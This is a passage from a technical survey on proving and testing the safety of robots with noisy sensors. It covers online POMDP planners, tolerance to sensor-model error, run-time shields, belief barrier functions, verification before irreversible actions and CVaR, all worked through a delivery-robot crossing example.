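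The greatest obstacle is the number of inputs. Each of the 14 neurons in the parking network switches on along a line in the plane, and 14 lines divide a plane into at most 106 pieces. If a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, every combination of on and off can occur. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a single layer of 1,000 neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹.

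Even if the team could compute these regions for a camera network, it would also need a formula for the image at every position, including shadows, dirt and other vehicles, and it rarely has one. The parking network avoids this problem because it receives the car's coordinates directly. Yan and colleagues propose approximating the regions as future work. For a camera network of ordinary size, a table of measured error rates is still the practical choice.

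### Searching from the current belief

Some robots plan during operation because they have too many possible states for an offline solver or learn the details of their task only on arrival. At each step, the robot searches a tree of possible futures from its current belief, takes the best first action, gets a sensor reading and searches again.

POMCP and DESPOT are two well-known planners of this type. POMCP draws a possible state from the belief, simulates a run of actions and readings, and records the reward at each point in the tree. It then repeats this, favouring actions that have done well but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. DESPOT fixes a set of random scenarios in advance and builds the tree only from readings that occur in them. Both can use a simulator instead of a full table of probabilities.

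Sampling can miss rare accidents. Suppose DESPOT uses 500 scenarios to evaluate the two-look policy, which has a collision probability of 0.001. With probability 0.61, none of the scenarios contains a collision, and the estimated risk is zero. DESPOT computes lower and upper bounds as it searches, but these bounds apply to the sampled scenarios, so they can coincide at a wrong value.

### Deterministic, probable and asymptotic guarantees

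Planners that run during operation offer guarantees of very different strength. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) proves both a stronger and a weaker guarantee for the same method, which saves time by leaving sensor readings out of parts of the planning tree.

The deterministic guarantee compares the real robot with two imaginary ones. One ignores its readings at chosen points in the tree, which can't help it, so its best value is a lower bound. The other sees the true state at those points, as in the full-observability bound, so its best value is an upper bound. At the crossing, this gives the following bounds for the first action:

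| First action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Look | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Detour | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Go | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Looking is at least as good as either alternative, so the robot can look before working out what it would do after any reading. If the ranges overlap, the planner puts some readings back into the tree, which tightens the bounds. The bounds reach the exact values after finitely many changes.

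This result has a serious limitation for a safety claim, because it proves that looking is the best first action but shows only that the value lies between 0.95 and 0.995. A planner can stop as soon as its bounds show which action is best, long before they determine the accident rate. The theorem also assumes that the planner calculates both bounds exactly, whereas Kong and Indelman's programs estimate them from samples.

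For one of these programs, AT-SparsePFT, they prove a guarantee that holds with high probability. It represents each belief by a set of particles, which are sampled states with weights. C is the number of particles or the number of readings sampled per action, whichever is smaller. With |A| actions, L decisions and values of at most V, the probability is at least

1 − 2|A| · (|A| · C)ᴸ · exp(−Cλ² / 2V²)

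that the estimates of both bounds are within λ · L(L − 1)/2 of the correct figures. The crossing has three actions and up to three decisions, and V is 1. At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Samples C | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 75,000 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001 |

The planner would need this many samples at every branch, so the size of the tree grows with the third power of C. With 100 samples, the guaranteed bound is too loose to be useful for a probability. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound. If a planner estimated a success probability of 0.978 from 100 independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.015. That might be good enough for choosing an action, but it is seven times the permitted collision probability.

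The guarantee also limits the estimates' error only relative to a problem in which the belief consists of particles, so the team has to account separately for any difference between the particles and the true belief. It covers only one planning session. If a robot plans 3,000 times and each session has a 5% chance of exceeding the error bound, the team should expect up to 150 sessions to exceed it. Achieving 95% confidence across all sessions takes only moderately more samples, because the failure probability falls exponentially with C.

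The weakest guarantee is asymptotic. Kong and Indelman prove that, with suitable settings, AT-POMCP, their version of POMCP, converges in probability to the optimal value of a discrete POMDP as the number of simulations grows. This rules out an error that persists however many simulations are run, but it gives no error bound for any particular number of simulations, so the theorem can't be used to quantify the safety of a robot that has 50 milliseconds to decide.

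The methods save time. In a navigation task with noisy position signals, AT-SparsePFT took 21 seconds, compared with 346 for the standard method, and achieved almost the same average reward (12.50 compared with 12.64). AT-POMCP achieved an average reward of 7.53 with 50 milliseconds of planning, slightly more than ordinary POMCP did with 2.5 seconds. These averages are over 100 and 20 runs respectively, far too few to measure the rate of rare collisions.

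### How much of the tree a proof needs

A planner can also get a deterministic bound on the accident probability from an unfinished tree. It adds up the exact probability of failure in the histories it has examined, then counts every other history as a failure. If the examined histories have a total probability of 0.97 and contribute 0.0005 to the failure probability, the policy's true failure probability is between 0.0005 and 0.0305. To meet a limit of 0.002, the planner would have to leave no more than 0.0015 of the total probability unexamined.

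Whether this is feasible depends on how predictable the readings are. Suppose a mission has ten steps, with ten possible readings at each. If all readings are equally likely, there are ten billion histories, and examining a million of them covers a probability of only 0.0001. If one reading has probability 0.99 at every step, the 3,736 histories with at most two unexpected readings cover a probability of 0.9999. The planner needs the actual probabilities to calculate how much probability is missing, and a simulator that only produces samples doesn't provide them.

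Kong and Indelman also try to prove in advance that the robot can carry out its next action without planning again. This requires the same action to be best whatever the next reading is. Their bounds use the ratio of the lowest to the highest probability of any reading in any reachable state. At the crossing this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. The method multiplies the lower bounds by one ninth and the upper bounds by nine, so it can show that one action is better than another only if it is worth at least 81 times as much.

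This approach works better when the readings give little information about the state, or when the planner considers only the most likely readings and replans after any other. In a tunnel navigation task where the planner considered the four most likely readings, the robot skipped planning at 24% of steps, and its average reward was 231.3 instead of 235.7.

For certification, the deployed controller is the entire planner, including its simulator, random sampling and time limit, so even running it on a slower processor makes it a different controller. The value the planner computes at one step is not a safety claim for the whole mission. The team must either prove a bound for every decision the planner may make or test the planner over many complete missions, on hardware with the same computing budget as the deployed robot.

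### Controllers without an explicit belief

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on very broad data and adapted to many tasks. Some robots use one to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. An engineer can't read the probability of an obstruction from such a controller. Its memory, if it has any, consists of recent images, text and internal values. A version that receives only the latest image can't even follow the two-look rule, which requires memory.

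A controller without a belief can still be given a bound in principle, because any controller's accident probability is well defined once the team has a model of the surroundings and knows how the controller responds to its inputs. The problem is the number of possible inputs. If a language model receives only the last eight observations, each either "blocked" or "clear", there are 511 possible inputs, counting the shorter sequences at the start. The team can run the language model on all of them, record the probability of each action, and check the result as a finite-state controller. If the input is a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, there are more than 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

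The team could instead use the foundation model only for perception, measure its error rates in each true state, and have a conventional planner maintain the belief and choose actions. All the earlier bounds then apply, as long as the measured error rates remain valid.

If the foundation model has to choose the actions, the team can still bound the harm by restricting what it can do. Suppose a separate program lets the robot go only after two "clear" readings in a row from the original sensor. The foundation model can choose when to look and when to take the detour. The team then computes the highest collision probability that any controller could cause under this rule. It should assume that this worst controller knows the true state, because the camera images may reveal more than the modelled sensor does. This also makes the calculation easier, because it no longer involves beliefs. The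 result depends on how many looks the program allows:

| Looks allowed per crossing | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 0.0028 |
| No limit | 0.1 |

With up to three looks, the robot meets its limit of 0.002 however badly the foundation model behaves, provided the sensor's errors are independent and the robot can't bypass the program. With four looks, a controller that keeps requesting another look could exceed the limit.

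Without such a restriction, the team can only test. The statistical limits for simulated runs apply to a network of any size, but the written instruction is now also an input, so the instructions in the runs also have to resemble those the robot will receive in service. Testing only "deliver this parcel" gives the team no evidence about how the robot will behave when told "deliver this parcel, and hurry".

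## Guarding against a wrong sensor model

Every bound so far assumes that the observation model is correct. If the delivery robot's camera misses 20% of obstructions instead of 10%, the two-look policy collides at 0.4% of crossings, twice the permitted rate, and checking the solver's arithmetic will not reveal the problem. A team can work out how large an error its controller tolerates, or plan for a range of errors from the start. It can also add a program that runs on the robot and blocks an action when the evidence for its safety is too weak.

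### How far the miss rate can rise

For the two-look policy, the calculation takes one line. With a miss rate of m, the collision probability is 0.1 × m², which reaches the limit of 0.002 when

m = √0.02 ≈ 0.141

The miss rate can therefore be 0.041 above its estimate of 0.1. The false-alarm rate doesn't affect this figure.

The upper confidence limit on the miss rate from 300 test frames was 0.133, so the claim holds despite the uncertainty in the data, but only by a small margin. Suppose dirt on the lens adds 0.005 to the miss rate every month. The robot stays within its limit for eight months if the true rate starts at 0.1, but exceeds it before the end of the second month if the rate starts at 0.133. The team should base its cleaning schedule on the starting rate of 0.133.

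The figure of 0.141 also assumes that exactly one crossing in ten is blocked and that the errors are independent. These two assumptions and the assumed miss rate share the same safety margin. At a miss rate of 0.12, the share of blocked crossings can rise to 13.9%, but at 0.141 it can't rise above 10%.

### The largest tolerable deviation

A controller with dozens of memory nodes has no such simple formula. Kraske and colleagues developed a method for finding the tolerance of any finite-state controller. Let Z₀ be the measured observation model, V(Z) the controller's value when the real sensor follows model Z, and Δ the loss of value that the team can accept. The method finds the largest δ for which

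V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every Z within δ of Z₀

"Within δ" means that no entry in the table of error rates differs by more than δ. All the entries may change at once, as long as each row still sums to 1. At the crossing, if the value is the probability of not colliding, Δ is the safety margin of 0.001 and δ is 0.041.

Under this definition, a reading with probability zero in the measured model keeps probability zero, so the analysis leaves out new kinds of error, such as TaxiNet misreading a left heading as a right one. A safety team can include these errors by giving those readings a small positive probability.

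δ is also an absolute change, so a δ of 0.01 raises a miss rate of 0.1 to 0.11 but multiplies a miss rate of 0.001 by eleven. Because the same δ applies to every entry, a single sensitive entry can keep it small, even if that entry is very unlikely to drift. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show which entries matter most, and leave this to future work.

### Fixed errors and errors that vary

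The result depends on whether the real sensor's error rates, which differ from the measured ones, stay the same throughout the mission. In the "sticky" version of the problem, the sensor has one fixed table of error rates. In the "non-sticky" version, the rates may also depend on the history of actions and readings, so they can change from step to step.

The rover that measures sand before entering a corridor shows the difference. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. It enters the corridor if it gets exactly one of the two measurements, size or texture, wrong. Each measurement is correct with probability 0.99 in the original model, and with δ = 0.1 this can fall to 0.89.

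If the errors are fixed, the worst case is an accuracy of 0.89 for both measurements, and the rover gets stuck with probability

0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.196

Poor texture readings make the first combination of errors more likely but the second less likely. If the errors can vary, the worst case no longer has to accept this trade-off. The texture reading can have an accuracy of 0.89 after the rover has read "large" and 0.99 after it has read "small":

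0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.99 = 0.207

The rover's worst-case value is 0.852 with fixed errors and 0.847 with varying ones. If the team accepts a 10% loss of value, the tolerable deviation is 0.108 for fixed errors and 0.101 for varying ones. Fixed errors are a special case of varying ones, so the tolerance for varying errors is never larger. A team that isn't sure which kind of error applies can safely use the smaller figure.

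At the crossing, both versions give 0.041, because a higher miss rate makes a collision more likely at either look. The varying version also covers some correlated errors, where a first miss makes a second more likely, as long as the probability of a second miss is at most 0.141. The glare described earlier is far outside this range, because it raises that probability to 0.325. Covering it would take a δ of 0.225, and the worst-case collision probability would be 0.0106, about three times the true figure of 0.00325, because the method would also raise the first look's miss rate. Adding glare to the hidden state gives a much better answer.

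### Finding the tolerance by bisection

Every observation model within some δ of the measured one is also within any larger δ. The worst-case value can therefore only fall or stay the same as δ grows, and a single threshold separates the tolerable deviations from the intolerable ones. Kraske and colleagues find it by bisection, which halves the range of possible answers at each step. At the crossing, the search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and continues like this:

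| δ tested | Worst collision probability | Within 0.002? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.036 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.0123 | No |
| 0.125 | 0.0051 | No |
| 0.0625 | 0.0026 | No |
| 0.03125 | 0.0017 | Yes |
| 0.046875 | 0.0022 | No |

After 24 tests, the remaining range is narrower than 10⁻⁷. The program returns its lower end, which has passed the test.

Finding the worst-case value for each δ takes most of the work. As in the check of a fixed controller, the program pairs each hidden state with each memory node to form a Markov chain. For varying errors, the error rates could depend on the entire history, which would make the problem infinitely large. Kraske and colleagues prove that letting the rates depend on the controller's current memory node is enough. The program can then choose the worst error rates for each pair separately. It starts every reading at its lowest permitted probability, then assigns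 the remaining probability to the readings with the worst consequences.

Each step of the chain must have two parts, first the robot's movement and then the sensor reading. If the program put a single interval around the product of their probabilities, the worst case could use probabilities for the sensor readings that don't sum to 1, which no real sensor could have.

With varying errors, the whole calculation takes polynomial time. Fixed errors are harder to analyse because the same unknown rate appears in many parts of the chain, so the program can't choose it separately for each one. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, and the time may grow exponentially with the number of unknown rates. The difference shows in the running times:

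| Problem | States | Memory nodes | Varying errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 | 801 | 21 | 1.7 s | 2 min |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 30 | 6 min | 3.5 hours |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 16 | 0.006 s | 4.6 min |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 26 | 0.013 s | Out of memory |

The largest problem with varying errors, an 8 × 8 RockSample with 16,385 states, took 31 minutes. Its chain had 1.5 million states.

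The method needs either a discount factor below 1 or a fixed number of steps. A collision probability isn't discounted, so the team has to state the mission length, as it did for several of the earlier bounds. The programs compute values to within about 10⁻⁷, an error that hardly matters against a limit of 0.002.

### What the tolerances look like

Tolerances vary widely between problems. In the tiger problem, a deviation of only 0.0031 can reduce the value by 5%. In the 5 × 5 RockSample, a 5% loss requires a deviation of 0.14, and even the most misleading sensor can't reduce the value by more than 35%. These percentages refer to total reward, so they don't show how much more often accidents happen.

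In a larger version of the rover's corridor problem, Kraske and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of value and found a tolerance of 0.2. They then simulated the worst case 10,000 times. When the corridor was passable, the rover took the longer route more often but still arrived. When it was impassable, the rover got stuck more often. Nearly all the permitted loss came from rovers that never reached the target, so a team that allowed the loss expecting only some extra driving would have accepted a higher risk of losing the rover.

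Some policies keep much of their value even with a poor sensor. In one case study, a cancer screening policy is worth 98.5 quality-adjusted life years with a test that misses 20% of early cancers and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. Once the permitted loss reaches about 48 years, any test accuracy is acceptable. The disease is rare and the policy waits at least four periods before each test, so much of the value doesn't depend on the test.

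The most useful case for a safety team compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts. One relies on a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other is designed for a machine that is 90.2% accurate. Both let through about one faulty part in 100, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error.

At the crossing, too, two controllers with the same computed risk can differ greatly in how much sensor degradation they tolerate. A robot with a miss rate of 0.01 that looks once has a collision probability of 0.001, the same as a robot with a miss rate of 0.1 that looks twice. But the first robot reaches its limit at a miss rate of 0.02, a deviation of 0.01, while the second can tolerate a deviation of 0.041. This is a good reason to report the tolerance along with the bound.

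### Planning for a known range of errors

If the team already knows a range for each error rate, it can look for a controller that works throughout that range. The model is then an interval POMDP, in which some probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and the planner solves

max over policies π of min over Z in the range of V(π, Z)

This is called robust planning. Kraske and colleagues trace the interval approach to *Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000), which deals with models with visible states. For hidden states, they point to *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) and *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025). The second paper's method repeatedly picks a pessimistic model from the range and computes a finite-state controller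 for it.

Suppose the miss rate at the crossing lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and the false-alarm rate between 0.15 and 0.25. The two-look policy now has a worst-case collision probability of 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225, which is over the limit. A robust planner that doesn't randomise therefore has to send the robot on the detour every time, and the probability of on-time arrival falls from 0.978 to 0.95. If the true miss rate is below 0.141, as it is over most of the range, this loss is unnecessary because the two-look policy would have met the limit.

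The caution is justified as long as the team can't rule out the top of the range. More test data would narrow the range. With 300 misses in 3,000 frames, the upper limit was 0.11, and the two-look policy would pass easily. A better plan can also help, such as letting the robot look a third time and go only after three "clear" readings, which would lower its worst-case collision probability to 0.0003. A robust planner can find such plans, whereas analyzing a fixed controller can only show that it fails.

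A second kind of caution, assuming that every error rate is at the worst end of its interval at once, is harder to defend because a real sensor is very unlikely to be at all those limits together. If the planner also lets the rates change at every step, it protects against combinations that no sensor with fixed errors can produce. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "stickiness" for whether the rates stay fixed, and shows that this assumption affects the resulting policy as well as its value. The team therefore has to decide before planning whether to treat the errors as fixed.

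The tolerance analysis is still needed with robust planning, because the intervals can be wrong too. The method of Kraske and colleagues also works on a robust policy, where it shows how far the sensor's behavior can drift beyond the range the planner allowed for.

### Blocking actions by what is possible

A shield blocks unsafe actions at run time. It works with any controller, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, because it only checks the action the controller proposes.

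The simplest shield under partial observability uses no probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal describe one from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023). It tracks the set of states the robot could be in, given its past actions and observations. Before deployment, a program checks every set that can arise and finds those from which the robot can certainly stay safe. At run time, the shield allows only actions that keep the robot within those sets.

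This shield's guarantee depends on which readings are possible in each state, not on how often they occur. If the miss rate at the crossing doubles, the guarantee still holds, because "clear" was already a possible reading at a blocked crossing. The guarantee fails only if the sensor produces a reading that is impossible under the model.

The disadvantage is that noisy sensors rarely rule anything out. After two "clear" readings, the crossing still has a 0.0017 probability of being blocked. The shield therefore never lets the robot go, however many times the robot looks. The shield would be useful at the crossing only if some reading proved that the way was clear.

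### A shield built from intervals

Scarbro and Mangal try to keep using probabilities without relying on a single estimate of them. They assume that the robot's movements are known exactly and that the error rates come from labelled test data. Their shield has two parts, one prepared before deployment and one that runs on the robot.

The first part lists the actions that would be allowed in each true state if the robot could see that state. An action is allowed if it keeps the robot within a safe set of states at the next step with probability at least g. Because this list doesn't involve the sensor, the team can compute it with existing methods for visible states.

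In the second part, the team uses the test data to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each sensor output in each state. Different probabilities within these intervals can lead to different beliefs after the same readings, so the shield keeps a set that contains all of these beliefs instead of a single distribution.

With the error ranges from the robust planning example, the probability that the crossing is blocked develops as follows:

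| Readings so far | Lowest | Point estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Clear" | 0.0065 | 0.0137 | 0.0217 |
| "Clear", "clear" | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0044 |

The highest value, 0.0044, comes from combining the highest miss rate with the highest false-alarm rate, which makes a "clear" reading as uninformative as possible. Going is allowed only if the crossing is clear, so the guaranteed safety of going after two "clear" readings is 1 − 0.0044 = 0.9956. A shield with a threshold β of 0.995 lets the robot go, and one with a threshold of 0.998 blocks it. If the shield used an ordinary belief, based only on the point estimates, it would let the robot go at both thresholds.

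With two states, the extreme values are easy to find. With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs can have a complicated, non-convex shape, and the number of corners to track grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After each action and reading, the shield recomputes the limits by solving linear programs, as follows:

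1. It applies the known transition probabilities to every belief within the current limits. This step is already linear.
2. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the reading. Both numbers are unknown, so their product isn't linear. The shield replaces it with a set of linear inequalities that contain every possible product and some impossible ones.
3. It divides by the total probability of the reading, as Bayes' rule requires. A change of variables turns this division into a linear constraint.
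4. It finds the highest and lowest possible probability of each state, with one linear program for each.

Another linear program then finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs within the limits, that the proposed action is on the list for the true state. The shield allows the action if this probability is at least β. The inequalities in the second step can only make the set of beliefs too large, so the shield may block a safe action but never allows one whose guaranteed safety is below the threshold.

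The shield also lets the error rates vary within their intervals at every step, which makes it somewhat overcautious if the real sensor's error rates are fixed. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared the guaranteed safety of each action with the lowest safety among a large sample of beliefs. The guarantee was lower by an average of 0.048 when the error rates varied from step to step and 0.063 when they were fixed. About a quarter of the 0.063 difference therefore came from allowing the rates to vary, and the rest from storing the set of beliefs as simple limits. A sample can miss the worst beliefs, so the true differences may be smaller.

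### Two probabilities that answer different questions

The guarantee has the following form, for a mission of H steps:

P_data( P_run(safe for H steps) ≥ (β · g)ᴴ ) ≥ λ

The inner probability is the probability that a run is safe. Given the intervals, each step is safe with probability at least β · g, and the shield multiplies this bound over H steps. The outer probability is the probability that test data collected in this way yields intervals that contain the true error rates.

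Suppose λ is 0.95 and the inner bound is 0.99. If 100 teams each collected their own data, about 95 or more of them would get a shield that keeps at least 99% of runs safe. The others would have no guarantee, and they wouldn't know it. Running more missions doesn't average out this risk, because every robot in a fleet uses the same intervals on every run. A safety claim should therefore state the two figures separately. Multiplying them into a single 94% would hide the possibility of a fault that all the robots share.

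The inner bound falls quickly with the length of the mission. In the experiments g was 1, so the bound is βᴴ:

| Problem | Steps | β | Guaranteed safety | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The bound is valid but far too low to certify anything. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.002 over 20 steps would require a β of 0.9999. With a sensor as noisy as TaxiNet's, a shield with that β would probably block almost every action. The bound is loose because it assumes that every step carries the full permitted risk of 1 − β, although most steps carry much less.

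The guarantee also requires the robot to choose an allowed action at every step, and sometimes there isn't one. At the crossing, the robot always has one because the detour is always safe. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop. A machine that has no safe way to stop needs a separate safety argument for what it does when the shield blocks every action.

### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. When the shield blocked the controller's choice, the robot took a random allowed action. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid and can get only three different readings across 50 states. CartPole is a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The fourth problem is a version of Refuel that hides whether the robot has crashed or has any fuel left.

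The next table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck because the shield blocked every action. Each shield uses the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The "sampled" shield tracks 500 individual beliefs instead of limits that enclose all possible beliefs, so it has no guarantee.

| Problem | States | Ordinary belief | Interval limits | Sampled | Possible states only |
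|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 35.5; 15.5 | 25.5; 21.5 | 26.5; 26.5 | 9; 91 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 16; 52.5 | 5.5; 80.5 | 8.5; 86 | 1; 99 |
| CartPole | 82 | 1.5; 0 | Too slow | 0.5; 0 | 1.5; 0 |
| Refuel | 344 | 0; 84 | Too slow | 0; 100 | Too large |

The interval shield reduced failures on both problems where it could run, but it also got stuck more often. If the aim is to complete the most runs safely, the ordinary belief does better. At its best threshold, it completed 63% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 53% for the interval shield, and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 31%. On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of runs and never got stuck, but it failed in the other 3%.

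The results were similar when the error rates within the intervals were chosen to cause as many failures as possible. On TaxiNet, the interval shield then failed in 27% of runs and the ordinary belief in 37.5%. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The intervals for Obstacle and Refuel came from artificial noise instead of test data, so the results on these two problems are little evidence of how well measured intervals work.

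The additional machinery isn't always worthwhile. In CartPole, the sensor readings nearly identify the state, and all the shields that could run performed about equally well.

The interval shield scales only to fairly small models. On TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for an ordinary belief. Both the number of linear programs and the size of each one grow with the number of states. TaxiNet needs 32 limits after every reading, while Refuel would need 688, each computed by a program with more than 1,000 variables. The sampled shield took 0.38 seconds per decision on Refuel, which may already be too slow for a moving robot.

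### Barrier functions on the belief

A robot that moves continuously may need a safety check many times a second, and checking a list of separate actions doesn't suit a motor that can take any speed. Control engineers often use a barrier function instead. This is a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller limits how fast h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

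If h is the distance to a wall and k is 0.5 per second, a robot 1 metre away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and one 0.2 metres away at up to 0.1 metres per second. The permitted speed shrinks to zero at the wall, so the robot never hits it. The safety program changes the planner's proposed movement only as much as needed to meet this condition.

Because a robot with noisy sensors can't measure its distance from a wall exactly, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, define barrier functions on the belief, the probability distribution over the robot's possible states. Their system separates three jobs that most planners handle in one search. One controller steers the robot toward the goal, another gathers information when the robot's state is too uncertain, and a safety filter adjusts their commands. The filter solves a small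 optimisation problem at each step, fast enough to run in real time even when more than 10,000 numbers describe the belief. They tested the system on a space-robotics platform that locates itself by bumping into walls, and report that it was safer and completed its task more often than planners with built-in constraints.

Earlier filters of this kind limited the risk at each moment separately, but these risks can add up over a mission, as they do over many crossings. Vahs and colleagues bound the risk over a whole period by applying conformal prediction to sample outcomes instead of labelled images. A guarantee at level 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted failure probability, needs at least (1 − δ)/δ samples, which is 499 for the crossing's limit of 0.002.

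This approach assumes more about the sensor than the interval shield does. It models each measurement as a function of the true state and random noise from a single distribution. The belief update relies on that distribution, with no interval to allow for errors in it. If the real noise is larger than the model's, the belief becomes too confident and the filter lets the robot get too close to the wall. More samples don't help if the team generates them with the same wrong noise model. The team could repeat the analysis with several noise levels, but that tests only the levels it chooses.

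### Sensing before an irreversible action

Some mistakes can't be undone. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust of soil, and months of commands failed to free it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety rule on the difference between such mistakes and those that only waste time. A foundation model plans the work of a maintenance robot at a lunar base, and a separate program decides which steps the robot may carry out.

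The program treats an action as irreversible if the robot can't return to its earlier situation with reversible actions. For example, removing a module from a live power unit permanently damages the connector. The robot may act on the planner's assumptions when the action is reversible, since a wrong assumption only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition by measurement. The program looks for the set of measurements that answers all the open questions with the least effort, while taking deadlines into account. A request for permission from Earth takes about five minutes, so the robot must send it at least that long before Earth drops below the horizon.

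The program records each fact as true, false or undecided. Only measurements and trusted initial information can change this status, not the planner's claims or the inventory records. After an action, the sensors can verify an effect, refute it or leave it unverified. An unverified effect becomes undecided, even if it was previously recorded as true or false. This prevents the robot from treating a camera view that shows nothing as evidence that the action worked.

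Huang and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an irreversible action when a precondition is false, however bad the planner or the records are. In 21,000 simulated missions, the robot took no hazardous action, whereas a robot that acted on unverified assumptions took one in 7% of them. The median mission took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run of the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot verified the preconditions of every action. Limiting the checks to irreversible actions therefore avoids most of the added time.

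The proof assumes that measurements are sound, meaning that whatever the sensors verify is true. The 21,000 missions relied on the same assumption, so they test whether the program follows its rule, but not whether the rule is safe with noisy sensors. At the crossing, going is an irreversible action whose precondition is that the way is clear. If the robot accepted one "clear" reading as proof, it would satisfy the rule every time and still collide at 1% of crossings.

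The team can replace soundness with a measured error rate. Suppose each check verifies a false precondition with probability at most ε. By the union bound, a mission with n checks runs an irreversible action on a false precondition with probability at most n · ε. The crossing sensor misses twice in two independent looks with probability 0.01. With that value as ε and 20 checks, the bound is 0.2. Reducing the bound to 0.002 requires an ε of 0.0001, or four independent looks for every check.

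## Safety properties that an expected value does not capture

A bound on an expected value limits the average over all possible outcomes in the model. People who distrust such a bound as a safety claim usually care about something else, such as how bad an accident is, who is in front of the robot, or whether someone is tampering with the camera.

Many of these objections are to the choice of reward. The probability of any event is an expected value, so the same method can measure the chance of a serious injury within ten years just as well as an average delivery time. If the expected value leaves out something important, a team should first try a different reward, or add a variable to the state so that the reward can depend on it. Some properties need a different mathematical object, such as a worst case over everything an attacker might do. No calculation made with a model can account for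 a hazard missing from that model.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study when a single reward can replace an objective built from several rewards, assuming the robot can see its state. The single reward must be defined on the same states and rank all policies in the same order as the objective. This is possible only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate expected totals. No such reward can therefore express the goal of making the lowest of several values as high as possible, unless one of the values is always the lowest. The same is true of maximising one value while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases.

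The test is strict because the reward must put all policies in the right order, not just put the right policy first. If only the top policy had to be right, any deterministic rule from states to actions would pass, because some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate also keep the set of states fixed, whereas a safety team can enlarge it.

### Severity and the worst outcomes

Suppose the delivery robot comes in two versions. The slow one looks once and creeps across. It collides at 1 crossing in 100 and does 1 unit of damage each time. The fast one looks twice and crosses at full speed. It collides at 1 crossing in 1,000 and does 10 units of damage each time. Both have an expected damage of 0.01 per crossing. A limit of 0.002 on the probability of collision per crossing would rule out the slow robot and allow the fast one, although the fast one does ten times as much damage when it hits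 someone.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average damage in the worst fraction α of outcomes. For damage X, it is

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of ( w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α )

The best w is the damage level that separates the worst fraction α of crossings from the rest. With α = 0.002, the worst 2 in 1,000 crossings of the slow robot are both collisions, so its CVaR is 1. For the fast robot, one of the 2 is a collision and the other is harmless, so its CVaR is 5. The formula gives the same results, with w = 1 for the slow robot and w = 0 for the fast one.

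| α | Slow robot | Fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 |

CVaR separates the two robots only if α is below 0.01, the collision probability of the slow one. A team that set α to 0.05 out of habit would get the same CVaR for both. If every collision does damage of 1, CVaR is min(p/α, 1), where p is the collision probability, so it adds nothing to a limit on p.

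The team can still use expected values to bound CVaR. For any fixed w, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expected value, provided the state records the damage so far. CVaR is the lowest of these values, so every w gives a valid upper bound. The team can pick a w, compute the expected damage in excess of w with a model checker, and certify the CVaR of a fixed controller with its existing tools. Separate limits on minor and serious collisions would also work and are easier to explain.

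Planning for CVaR is harder. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compare three ways of doing it:

- **Static CVaR** applies the measure to the total cost of the mission. The planner then has to track the whole distribution of the total, which makes dynamic programming intractable.
- **Iterated CVaR** applies it at every step to the value of the next belief, so the planner prepares for unlucky readings again and again.
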